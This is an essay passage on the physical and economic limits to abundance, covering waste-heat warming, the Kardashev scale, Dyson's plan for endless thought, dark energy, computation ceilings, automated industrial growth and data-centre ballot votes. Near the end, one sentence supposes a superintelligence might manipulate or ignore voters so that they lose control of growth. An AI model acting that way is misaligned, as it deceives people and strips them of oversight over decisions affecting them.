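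Steady growth would close the gap quickly, because a factor of 6,400 is fewer than 13 doublings. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, waste heat would equal absorbed sunlight in about 300 years. At 15 percent a year, it would take about 63 years.

A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction r of absorbed sunlight, Balbi and Lingam's model gives the new average surface temperature as

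T = 288 × (1 + r)^(1/4) kelvin

where 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, is roughly today's average. At 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, the Earth would warm by 0.7 degrees. At 100 percent it would warm by 54 degrees, to an average of 69 °C. The formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that the warming itself might cause, so it probably gives too low a figure. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to heavily industrial regions in 2100, they got 0.36 degrees, where a detailed climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54.

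Serious harm would begin well before waste heat matched sunlight. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6 degrees might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 degrees would make large areas uninhabitable for humans. With about 42 degrees of warming, the planet could start losing its water to space. By their formula, waste heat would cause these levels of warming when it reached about 9, 18 and 72 percent of absorbed sunlight. At 3 percent annual growth, it would reach the first level in about 210 years and the last about 70 years later.

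None of this prevents weak post-scarcity. Limiting waste heat to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would still allow 64 times today's energy use, enough for each person to use more than twelve times what the average American uses now.

### Why sunlight heats the planet less than fusion

Fusion releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of its heat is extra. Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the Earth anyway, because the planet reflects only about 30 percent of the light that reaches it. Of every 100 joules that fall on an ideal, perfectly black panel, the Earth would on average have absorbed about 70 without the panel. The panel therefore adds about 30 joules of heat, compared with 100 from the same amount of fusion energy.

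The difference is smaller for real machines. A black solar panel that turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would add 1.2 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 joules.

Perfectly efficient panels covering the whole planet would collect about 9,000 times today's energy use and warm the Earth by 27 degrees. Fusion on the same scale would warm it by 72 degrees. Collectors in orbit that beamed their power down would be no better than fusion, because they would bring in energy from light that would otherwise miss the Earth.

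A superintelligence might make room for more waste heat by building a sunshade in space. But with its present atmosphere and temperature, the Earth radiates only about 1.22 × 10^17 watts, so even blocking all sunlight would allow no more waste heat than that. Removing the whole greenhouse effect as well would raise the limit by about 60 percent. Any energy use beyond that would have to happen away from Earth.

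### Could AI bring the limit closer?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon growing energy demand would reach physical limits. They estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion plants could burn, holds enough energy for about 25 billion years at today's rate of use, but only about 680 years if demand grew by 3 percent a year. Waste heat would stop that growth much sooner. They set the heat limit at an average surface temperature equal to the boiling point of water, which would be reached after about 330 years.

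Nachtrieb and Smith find that at 15 percent annual growth, the boiling point would arrive after 67 years, and energy demand would match the Sun's entire output after about 200. They take this rate from the recent growth in electricity use by AI data centres and apply it to all human energy use. But by their own figures, AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Gurses estimates that all data centres account for about 0.7 percent of humanity's energy supply. If only data centres' energy use grew at 15 percent, it would take 33 years to reach humanity's current total, and the boiling point would be about 100 years away.

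Growth could also slow for ordinary reasons, such as rising electricity prices and more efficient computers, which Nachtrieb and Smith mention. But a century is not long in any case, and 15 percent might be a low estimate if machines built other machines with little human help.

Some companies already want to move computing into orbit, where computers can radiate their waste heat into space without warming the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rival rocket company that would also gain from such a move.

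### The Kardashev scale

In its application, SpaceX cited a move towards a "Type II" civilisation. The term comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 sorted possible civilisations by the power they use. A Type II civilisation uses as much as its star gives out, and a Type III civilisation as much as its galaxy. Kardashev's Type I was close to what humanity used at the time. Astronomers now usually follow Carl Sagan, who turned the types into a continuous scale:

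K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts, and each whole step multiplies it by ten billion, or about 33 doublings. Humanity is at 0.73, but because the scale is logarithmic, reaching Type I would take about 530 times as much power as we use now.

| Power used | Watts | Multiple of 2025 use | Doublings from 2025 | Years at 3 percent growth | Years at 15 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
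| Type I | 10^16 | 530 | 9 | 210 | 45 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 6,400 | 13 | 300 | 63 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^13 | 44 | 1,040 | 220 |
| Type III | 10^36 | 5 × 10^22 | 75 | 1,770 | 370 |

(Nachtrieb and Smith's times are slightly shorter because they compound growth continuously.)

Balbi and Lingam conclude that waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable at between 0.85 and 0.9 on this scale. That range looks too low, because by their own temperature formula a civilisation at 0.9 would warm the Earth by only about 0.6 degrees. Warming would reach six degrees almost exactly at Type I, and 42 degrees at about 1.09.

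The Sun gives out about three billion times as much power as the Earth absorbs. A civilisation that already used all the power the Earth absorbs would need only 32 doublings to use the Sun's entire output, which would take about 740 years at 3 percent annual growth. It would need the output of a second Sun within another 23 years.

The Type III row is impossible at either growth rate, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and a civilisation can't expand faster than light. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the size at which this limit would start to slow growth. When a sphere of radius R expands at light speed c, its volume grows at a fractional rate of 3c/R. At 3 percent growth, the civilisation could no longer add stars fast enough once its territory reached 100 light years in every direction. At 15 percent, it would reach that point at 20 light years.

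### How long a steady civilisation could last

A civilisation that stopped growing could make the same resources last far longer, especially if it used its fuel efficiently. Gurses compares how much of a fuel's mass different processes turn into energy. Burning hydrogen in oxygen converts less than a billionth, and fusing hydrogen into helium converts 0.7 percent. Matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole can release up to 32 percent of its mass as energy. Supplying humanity's energy for 2025 would have taken about 940 tonnes of hydrogen in a fusion reactor, or 21 tonnes of any matter spiralling into such a black hole.

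The Sun will fuse hydrogen for about another five billion years, and nearly all its light will escape unused. If engineers could take the Sun apart and fuse its hydrogen only as needed, that hydrogen could meet humanity's present energy demand for more than 10^24 years. This is far beyond present engineering, but it would break no known law of physics.

Even so, the energy supply would end. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years before they go out. Black holes give off energy as they evaporate, but one with the mass of the Sun emits only about 10^-28 watts and would take some 10^67 years to disappear. The heat death that Musk called terrible would follow. The literal claim that a Singularity would let us escape entropy depends on whether a clever enough civilisation could put off that end forever.

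### Dyson's plan for endless thought

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that in a universe that expands and cools forever, life could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy.

He assumed that a mind depends on the way its parts work together and could run on materials other than flesh. He also assumed that a copy of a mind running at half the temperature would think the same thoughts at half the speed. Each thought would produce the same entropy, and since heat is entropy times temperature, it would take half the energy. Suppose a mind halves its temperature after every million thoughts. Its thoughts would come ever more slowly, though it would not notice. The second million would take half as much energy as the first, the third would take a quarter, and the total would never exceed twice the energy of the first million.

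Waste heat limits how cold a mind can run. Halving its temperature halves both its speed of thought and the energy each thought uses, so it produces a quarter as much heat each second. But Dyson showed that the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, so that drops to an eighth. Below a certain temperature, the mind would produce heat faster than it could lose it.

Dyson's answer was hibernation. The mind would think for a while and then sleep while its radiators caught up, and as it cooled it would sleep for a larger share of the time. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), set out the mathematics. If the share of time awake falls in step with temperature T, and T falls with time t as t^-p, then

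- total thinking grows as ∫ t^(-2p) dt, which has no limit if p is at most 1/2;
- total energy grows as ∫ t^(-3p) dt, which stays finite if p is more than 1/3.

Any p between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore works. With p = 0.4, for example, the civilisation could divide its future into eras, each 32 times as long as the one before. Its temperature and the share of time it spent awake would both be a quarter of what they had been at the same point in the previous era. In each era it would do twice as much thinking as in the one before and use half as much energy.

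### Why accelerating expansion spoils the plan

Dyson made his plan before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation for the acceleration is a cosmological constant, which means that every cubic metre of space contains the same amount of energy even as space expands. Krauss and Starkman showed that Dyson's plan fails in such a universe.

The first reason is temperature. Accelerating expansion surrounds every observer with a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing that happens can ever affect them. Theory predicts that this horizon gives off extremely faint radiation at a constant temperature, which Gurses puts at 2.2 × 10^-30 kelvin. A mind could not cool below that temperature without a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved. Each thought would therefore need at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store of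 energy would support only a finite number of thoughts.

Second, the store is finite because expansion carries other galaxies out of reach. Krauss and Starkman estimated that light from beyond our local group of galaxy clusters will stretch by another factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years. After about two trillion years, its wavelength would exceed the distance to the horizon, so nobody here could detect it.

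Krauss and Starkman also argued that the plan would fail in any universe that expands forever. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock. The clock uses some energy, and a clock with a finite number of parts will eventually break. If it breaks while everyone is asleep, nobody will wake to repair it. In their view, reversible computing would not make the plan work either, because a mind that never erased anything would eventually have to stop learning, leaving only an "eternal reshuffling of the same data".

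Dyson did not accept this broader argument. According to *The Beginning and the End* (Vidal, 2013), he replied that it holds for digital computers but not for analogue ones, which represent information with continuously varying quantities. But he conceded that the plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, so both sides agree that thought must end in a universe with a cosmological constant. The question remains open for a universe without that acceleration.

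Order need not end soon. Krauss and Starkman calculated that even a finite supply of energy could in principle sustain creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10^50 years, which is more than 10^39 times the present age of the universe.

### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is still cooling. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that advanced civilisations might gather resources now and sleep until the universe was as cold as it would get. They suggested that this could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations among so many stars, a puzzle known as Fermi's paradox.

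Ćirković and Radujkov estimated in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* (2001) that if a civilisation could turn the whole mass of the Sun into usable energy, it could erase about 7 × 10^69 bits at the present temperature of the sky, 2.7 kelvin. At the horizon's temperature, the same energy would erase almost 10^100 bits, about 10^30 times as many. The microwaves left over from the early universe would cool to that temperature in about a trillion years, but Ćirković and Radujkov expected other faint sources, such as evaporating black holes, to keep the universe warmer than that for far longer.

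Charles Bennett, who showed that computers can work without erasing information, replied with Hanson and Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that there is no need to wait. They pointed out that the proposal assumes a civilisation can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the sky. It could instead put its entropy into the vast amounts of matter in today's universe that are still far from their greatest possible disorder.

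A store of particles with aligned spins, for example, loses at least one bit of order for each bit that a computer erases, whatever the temperature of the sky. The computer could therefore erase as many bits with it now as in a trillion years.

The reply removes the main reason for sleeping, because order is the scarce resource and waiting does not create more of it. Waiting also wastes resources. The Sun turns about four million tonnes of matter into light every second, and a sleeping civilisation would lose most of that energy unless it first put out its stars. Distant galaxies would also drift out of reach while it slept.

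### The most that anyone could compute

*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) estimates how much a civilisation could compute in total if it used every resource it could reach. The estimate is based on hypothetical machines that fly outwards at almost the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation, and beam it home.

If a machine went more than halfway to the horizon, the energy it beamed back would never arrive, so only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is usable. The expansion of space also weakens the beams on their way, leaving an eighth of the energy on average. The civilisation would therefore collect at most 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside its horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. At the horizon's temperature, that is enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

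This number is about 2^400. If computing power doubled every 18 months, as it did for decades, 400 doublings would take 600 years. Krauss and Starkman concluded that no civilisation could keep up such growth for longer.

Gurses gives a higher ceiling of about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations, meaning steps that set a random bit to a chosen value. It covers one causal region, the part of the universe within a single horizon. The ceiling comes from the most entropy the region can hold, about 3 × 10^122 in units of Boltzmann's constant, rather than from how much energy anyone could collect. Each operation adds at least ln 2 of those units, so dividing the maximum entropy by ln 2 gives the ceiling. It is the same whether the entropy ends up as heat or in a store of orderly matter, so it applies whichever side of the dispute about waiting is right.

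A civilisation that performed Kurzweil's 10^90 calculations per second, with one irreversible operation in each, would reach the ceiling after about 10^25 years. Reversible operations do not count towards this ceiling, but Gurses also derives a speed limit for them of about 2 × 10^103 operations per second for the whole region.

### What if dark energy changes?

All these limits assume that dark energy, whatever makes the universe's expansion speed up, is a cosmological constant. But astronomers now have some evidence that it changes over time.

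Most of the evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of millions of galaxies. Researchers combine this map with measurements of supernovae (exploding stars) and of microwaves from the early universe. According to *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, a review published in June 2026, the combined data favour dark energy that changes over time at up to 4.2 sigma. If dark energy were constant and scientists understood all the errors, chance would produce such a strong result about once in 37,000 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, before they announce a discovery.

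The strength of the evidence that dark energy is changing depends heavily on which supernova data researchers use. When one team recalibrated its supernova data, the result fell to 3.2 sigma, about one in 700. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested five models of how dark energy might change against three sets of supernovae and got results from 2.1 to 3.7 sigma. In the versions that fit best, dark energy grew denser in the past as space expanded, but is now thinning out.

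Newer observations leave open the possibility that dark energy is changing. Lea (2026) reported in September, in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae added to the evidence for change. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, do not quite fit the standard theory. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" by the finding that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

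Dark energy could weaken without ending the acceleration of the universe's expansion. Astronomers reaffirmed this year that the expansion is still speeding up, as Lea (2026) reported in June in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*. Even if we knew for certain that dark energy had changed over the past several billion years, we would not know what it will do over the next trillion.

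The limit on computation depends on the final density of dark energy. If the density falls but stays positive, a horizon will remain, but it will be larger and colder. In Gurses's formula, the limit is inversely proportional to this density, so a tenth of the density would allow ten times as many operations.

If dark energy keeps thinning out forever, the horizon's temperature also keeps falling, and the strongest objection to Dyson's plan disappears. This could happen even while the expansion accelerates, as long as each doubling of cosmic distances cuts dark energy's density by less than a factor of four. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (Freese and Kinney, 2002) found that life could persist indefinitely in some such models. Fading dark energy still wouldn't establish that endless thought is possible, because Krauss and Starkman's objections about alarm clocks and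 finite memory would still apply, and their argument that nobody can collect infinite energy does not depend on a cosmological constant.

If dark energy grew stronger instead, horizons would shrink and warm up, tightening the limits. Krauss and Starkman found that civilisations would do better to compute early in that case. In *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything*, Vaas (2009) considers a range of possible dark energies and judges most of them to be dead ends for life.

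Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse in a "Big Crunch". The physicist Frank Tipler once argued that this would be the best outcome for intelligence. In his "omega point" theory, a collapsing universe supplies unlimited energy, and minds think faster and faster, fitting infinitely many thoughts into the finite time before the end. This is Dyson's plan in reverse, with temperatures rising instead of falling. Tipler's theory requires the universe to collapse in a particular way and computers to keep working at temperatures and densities for which physicists have no tested theory.

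## How fast could automated production grow?

Sunlight could supply thousands of times as much energy as people use today, but first someone would have to build the factories that make solar collectors, and then the collectors themselves. How soon a superintelligence could create abundance therefore depends on how quickly machines can make more machines.

### Workers that factories can build

Suppose a factory has 100 machines and 100 people to run them. The owner could use the profits to buy another 100 machines, but they would stand idle unless another 100 people came to work. The world as a whole has the same problem.

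If robots and AI could do all the work, people could buy and accumulate labour in the same way as capital, which means machines, buildings and other equipment. Doubling both would double the output of goods, and the proceeds would pay for the next doubling.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out when this loop would make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, which they call explosive growth. Output would then double in less than 2.6 years. Their simplest model has no new inventions. It produces explosive growth if the hardware and electricity for a digital worker cost no more than

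s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people invest. If they invest 20 percent, the threshold is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that matching one human brain cost almost exactly that in 2023. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, however. If it were ten times higher, a digital worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produced. On the other hand, the price of computing was halving about every 2.5 years, which would cut the cost 16-fold in a decade. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

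New ideas would speed up growth further, because every factory can use the same blueprint at once. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling the resources for research would still eventually raise productivity by about 25 percent. Doubling everything would then multiply output by 2.5, and each doubling would come sooner than the one before. In the model, output reaches infinity on a definite date, but something the model leaves out, such as energy, would run short first. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

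Growth has sped up this sharply before. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson divides human history into periods of foraging, with a doubling time of about 250,000 years, farming, with about a thousand, and industry, with about fifteen. Three periods are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that today's growth rate is not fixed.

### How long a factory takes to copy itself

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect production to grow in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers, and the stock of factories and robots could double about once a year. That rate assumes that AI can do all cognitive work and that physical technology stays as it is today. Finally, machines built at the scale of molecules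 might copy themselves in days or weeks.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also finds that output could double roughly every year if robots replaced workers and factories used American production methods from 2017. The estimate draws on US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. Doubling steel production, for example, takes twice as much ore, electricity and rolling machinery, and the industries that supply these need more inputs too. Binder calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together, using a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann.

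The cost of robots would hardly slow growth. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of just over two years even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much.

Growth could be this fast mainly because an automated economy could reinvest much more of its output. People now consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder's yearly doubling assumes that people consume nothing. If they consumed half of all output, both output and consumption would double every 20 months.

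The calculation also has to account for raw materials. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so more expensive ore would do little harm, but cheap oil would run out once the economy was several times larger. Without fossil fuels, Binder expects the doubling time to be closer to two years than one.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose an economy would double every twelve months if new factories opened instantly. If each factory takes six months to come into use, the doubling time rises to nearly sixteen months. In an economy that would otherwise double every four months, the same delay raises the doubling time to about seven months, an increase of more than three quarters.

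Automated production would also take time to build up, since today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models investors who divert part of existing output to an autonomous sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If that sector doubles every year and investors add equipment worth 1 percent of the existing economy's capital each year, it will match the existing economy after about six years, or about three if they add ten times as much. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the two years after that.

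Better methods could shorten the doubling time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates four to eight months using only current or past techniques. Robot factories would not need offices or canteens. They could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed many workers but less machinery, which is an advantage when workers are cheap.

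Growth is also limited by how quickly a power system can produce the energy needed to build its own replacement. In an economy running on today's solar farms, this would take about 1.6 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a faster system, in which robots unroll panels like thin plastic sheeting on the ground and replace them after a year. This system could produce the energy needed to build it, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, in about ten days. With factories and delays included, the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month. This limit covers energy alone and assumes solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and might take longer to double.

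Chips are the least certain part of these estimates. In the comments on *Part 1*, readers suggested that the most advanced chips could delay everything else, because the machines that make them are so hard to build. The reply was that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, but that this bottleneck deserved a closer look. Their small share of the cost is weak evidence that they won't limit growth, since a shortage of even a cheap part can stop production.

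If the estimates are roughly right and automation is complete, the speed of growth would not be a major obstacle to weak post-scarcity. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After the slower start, that would require between three and four doublings, or about five and a half years at 20 months each. Yearly doubling could not last much longer on Earth, because after thirteen doublings of energy use, waste heat would about equal the sunlight Earth absorbs.

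### What one slow task can do

These estimates assume that machines can do every necessary task. Suppose instead that production requires two kinds of task and machines can do only one of them. If a and b are the productivity of the two kinds, output is

Y = 1/(0.9/a + 0.1/b)

At first a and b are both 1, so one unit of output takes 0.9 hours of the first kind of work and 0.1 hours of the second. If AI makes the first kind ten times as productive, raising a to 10, the total falls to 0.19 hours and workers can make 5.3 times as much. If a rises to 100, they can make 9.2 times as much. Even if a becomes infinite, each unit still takes 0.1 hours of the second kind of work, so output never rises more than tenfold.

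Improving the slow task raises this ceiling, so if b doubles, the ceiling doubles to 20. If machines can do the second kind of task too, and a and b rise together, output rises at the same rate and has no ceiling. Eventually, the whole economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential task improves. If a is already infinite and b doubles every ten years, for example, output also doubles every ten years.

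How serious this limit is depends partly on the share of tasks that machines can't do. Binder notes that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Binder expects people to have found a way to automate that task by then. But extra workers help only if labour is the bottleneck, and they can't shorten a five-year drug trial or create land beside a harbour.

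Erdil and Besiroglu get a larger figure by assuming that plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with superb ingredients, for example, might manage with a less skilled cook. They set the degree of substitution near the lower end of economists' estimates for machines and labour. On that assumption, if AI takes over 90 percent of tasks and everyone moves to the remaining 10 percent, output rises 100-fold. With no substitution, it would again rise only tenfold.

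They also warn that treating AI as infinitely productive exaggerates the gain. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, so AI would need far more chips to supply even as much labour as people do now.

### Where the growth models disagree

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They built on the economist William Baumol's observation that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As machines make most things cheap, a growing share of spending goes to whatever machines cannot do. In their model, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a steady, modest rate. But if AI takes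 over every task in both production and research, growth can explode.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses US data to estimate how fast such a change might happen. Jones and Tonetti find that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, nearly all the productivity growth since then would not have happened. They expect future growth to speed up, but very slowly. Output would be only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than if growth had stayed constant. The path over 75 years is nearly the same whether people eventually automate every task or always do a few themselves, because slow tasks hold output back for a long time.

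This forecast is the best reason to doubt that partial automation will transform the economy quickly. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because it is based on how automation has spread in the past, one task after another, and a machine that could do every job at once would break that pattern. Jones and Tonetti also call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated.

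*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the world at the end of those forecasts, where computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. Computers eventually take over all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them, and their share of total income falls towards zero.

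In this model, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power, or somewhat faster if computers also do scientific research. In that case, if computing power grew by 20 percent a year, output would grow by about 26 percent a year, using Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Restrepo concludes that there would be no singularity, in the sense of growth that keeps accelerating towards infinity.

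That conclusion depends on Restrepo's assumption that computing power grows at a fixed rate set outside the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that the economy makes its own digital workers, so greater output pays for more of them, which raises output further. Their assumption is more suitable if chip factories are automated, while Restrepo's is more suitable if something else, such as scarce materials or slow construction, limits the supply of chips.

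Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, ask economists to model how the economy produces computing power. They doubt that computing power will keep growing unaided. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms have made up for some of this slowdown. They also note that replacing workers is not enough for Restrepo's result if production also depends on scarce land, energy or minerals.

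Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines well enough to do all physical work too. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops this assumption. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often harder for machines than chess or algebra. In Bara's example, cognitive and physical work each account for half the value of output, and an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years but can't do all the physical work until year 92. Between those dates, workers receive half of all income. If some essential physical task can never be automated, they keep that half permanently.

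The dates are not useful as forecasts because the example uses a per-second estimate of the world's computing power as a yearly figure, and its economy has only half a million workers. The result also doesn't imply a ceiling on output, because in the formula unlimited thinking can make up for limited physical work. With a fixed number of workers, quadrupling computing power would still double output. Physical work that thinking cannot replace would be a much tighter limit, as in the case where b stays at 1.

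Restrepo and Bara therefore disagree about whether machines will ever be able to do all essential physical work. Restrepo has the better case in the long run, because people do this work with bodies made of ordinary matter and brains that use about 20 watts, so physics does not forbid a machine that does the same. It is much less certain how long engineers would need to build one cheaply, and Bara's argument could hold for decades.

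### Molecular manufacturing

Forethought's final stage depends on molecular manufacturing, another name for the molecular nanotechnology that Drexler argued for in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). In his design, tiny mechanisms in a vacuum press reactive molecules against a workpiece so that they bond at chosen points. Larger mechanisms join the resulting blocks into bigger ones until the product is large enough to hold.

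Small machines can work very fast. Moving at the same speed, an arm 100 nanometres long completes ten million times as many strokes as an arm one metre long. Drexler calculated that a one-kilogram system could make about a kilogram of product every hour. If the system could copy itself, the number of systems could double in about an hour.

Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, criticized the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. A single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, so the plan requires enormous numbers of machines that can copy themselves. Smalley argued that nobody could build even one. The machine would have to control all the atoms near a reaction, and its mechanical fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too big to fit in the space. He called this the "fat fingers"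 problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released.

Drexler replied that the design has no such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. The ribosome already builds proteins by bringing molecules together in a programmed order. When the two men debated again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler pointed out that he had proposed rigid machines working without water, not copies of living cells.

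Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was criticising a different design. But the ribosome shows only that one kind of molecular assembly works, and rigid machines operating in a vacuum would have to work quite differently. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended experiments.

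Researchers have since built some of the simplest pieces. In 2013 the chemist David Leigh's group made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular track, picks up amino acids in order and joins them, although it took hours to add each one. In 2025 researchers at CBN Nano Technologies used specially designed molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the tip of a probe. Nobody has built a molecular factory that can make useful quantities of anything or copy itself.

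Even a perfect molecular factory would need energy. Making a kilogram of a typical material from rock, air and water takes at least several million joules, and often tens of millions. At 20 million joules per kilogram, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself every hour would need all the sunlight falling on about 28 square metres, averaged over day and night. Starting from one factory, after forty hours of doubling the factories would need all the sunlight falling on about a fifth of the Earth's land.

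*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* concludes that nanotechnology would still take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it long distances. If everything happened locally, it might double in several days. Some algae double in a few hours, but they don't need infrastructure such as power lines and buildings. Molecular manufacturing could therefore grow much faster than ordinary robot factories, but energy and materials would still be limited.

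### Code, software and local consent in 2026

Software offers an early test of these arguments because programmers have used AI heavily. The formula for slow tasks can reproduce the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found between coding activity and software releases. If coding made up 36 percent of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as productive would increase releases by 30 percent, as in their data. Even infinitely fast coding would increase them by only 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, then test and approve it.

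This is good evidence that bottlenecks matter when AI does only part of a job, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI did the whole job, since a superintelligence could also design, test and approve software. Other factors may have contributed to the gap, such as programmers using AI for small changes that did not need a new release. The study also found that downloads did not rise to match the extra output, which suggests that demand is another limit. Even a company that can make unlimited software can't make people want it or give them more hours to use it.

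Growth also needs places to build. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

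The votes show that local consent can be a bottleneck, and that a company cannot remove it just by having better AI. But they took place where opposition was already strong enough to put the question on the ballot. Residents might also vote differently if developers paid for new power stations or shared the profits. A superintelligence might find bargains that satisfied both sides. It might also manipulate or ignore voters, who would then no longer control the growth.

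Blocking a site is also much easier than stopping growth. Binder argues that if one US state refused the robots, the industry would move to a neighboring state, and that a country that refused them would fall behind one that didn't. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and merchants to export machinery. Smugglers got both workers and machinery out of the country, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

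That comparison may underrate governments' power to slow growth. A smuggler could hide the plans for a spinning machine in a coat, but a large data centre needs a visible power supply. A few governments that controlled the supply of advanced chips could slow growth for years if they agreed to. But they would have to keep that agreement even though any country that broke it could double its industry every year or two.

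## Which goods stay scarce when machines can do the work?

If governments let automated industry grow until machines did all the work, the cost of making things would no longer include wages. Prices would still not fall to zero, because every good would use energy, matter, land or time that could have gone into something else.

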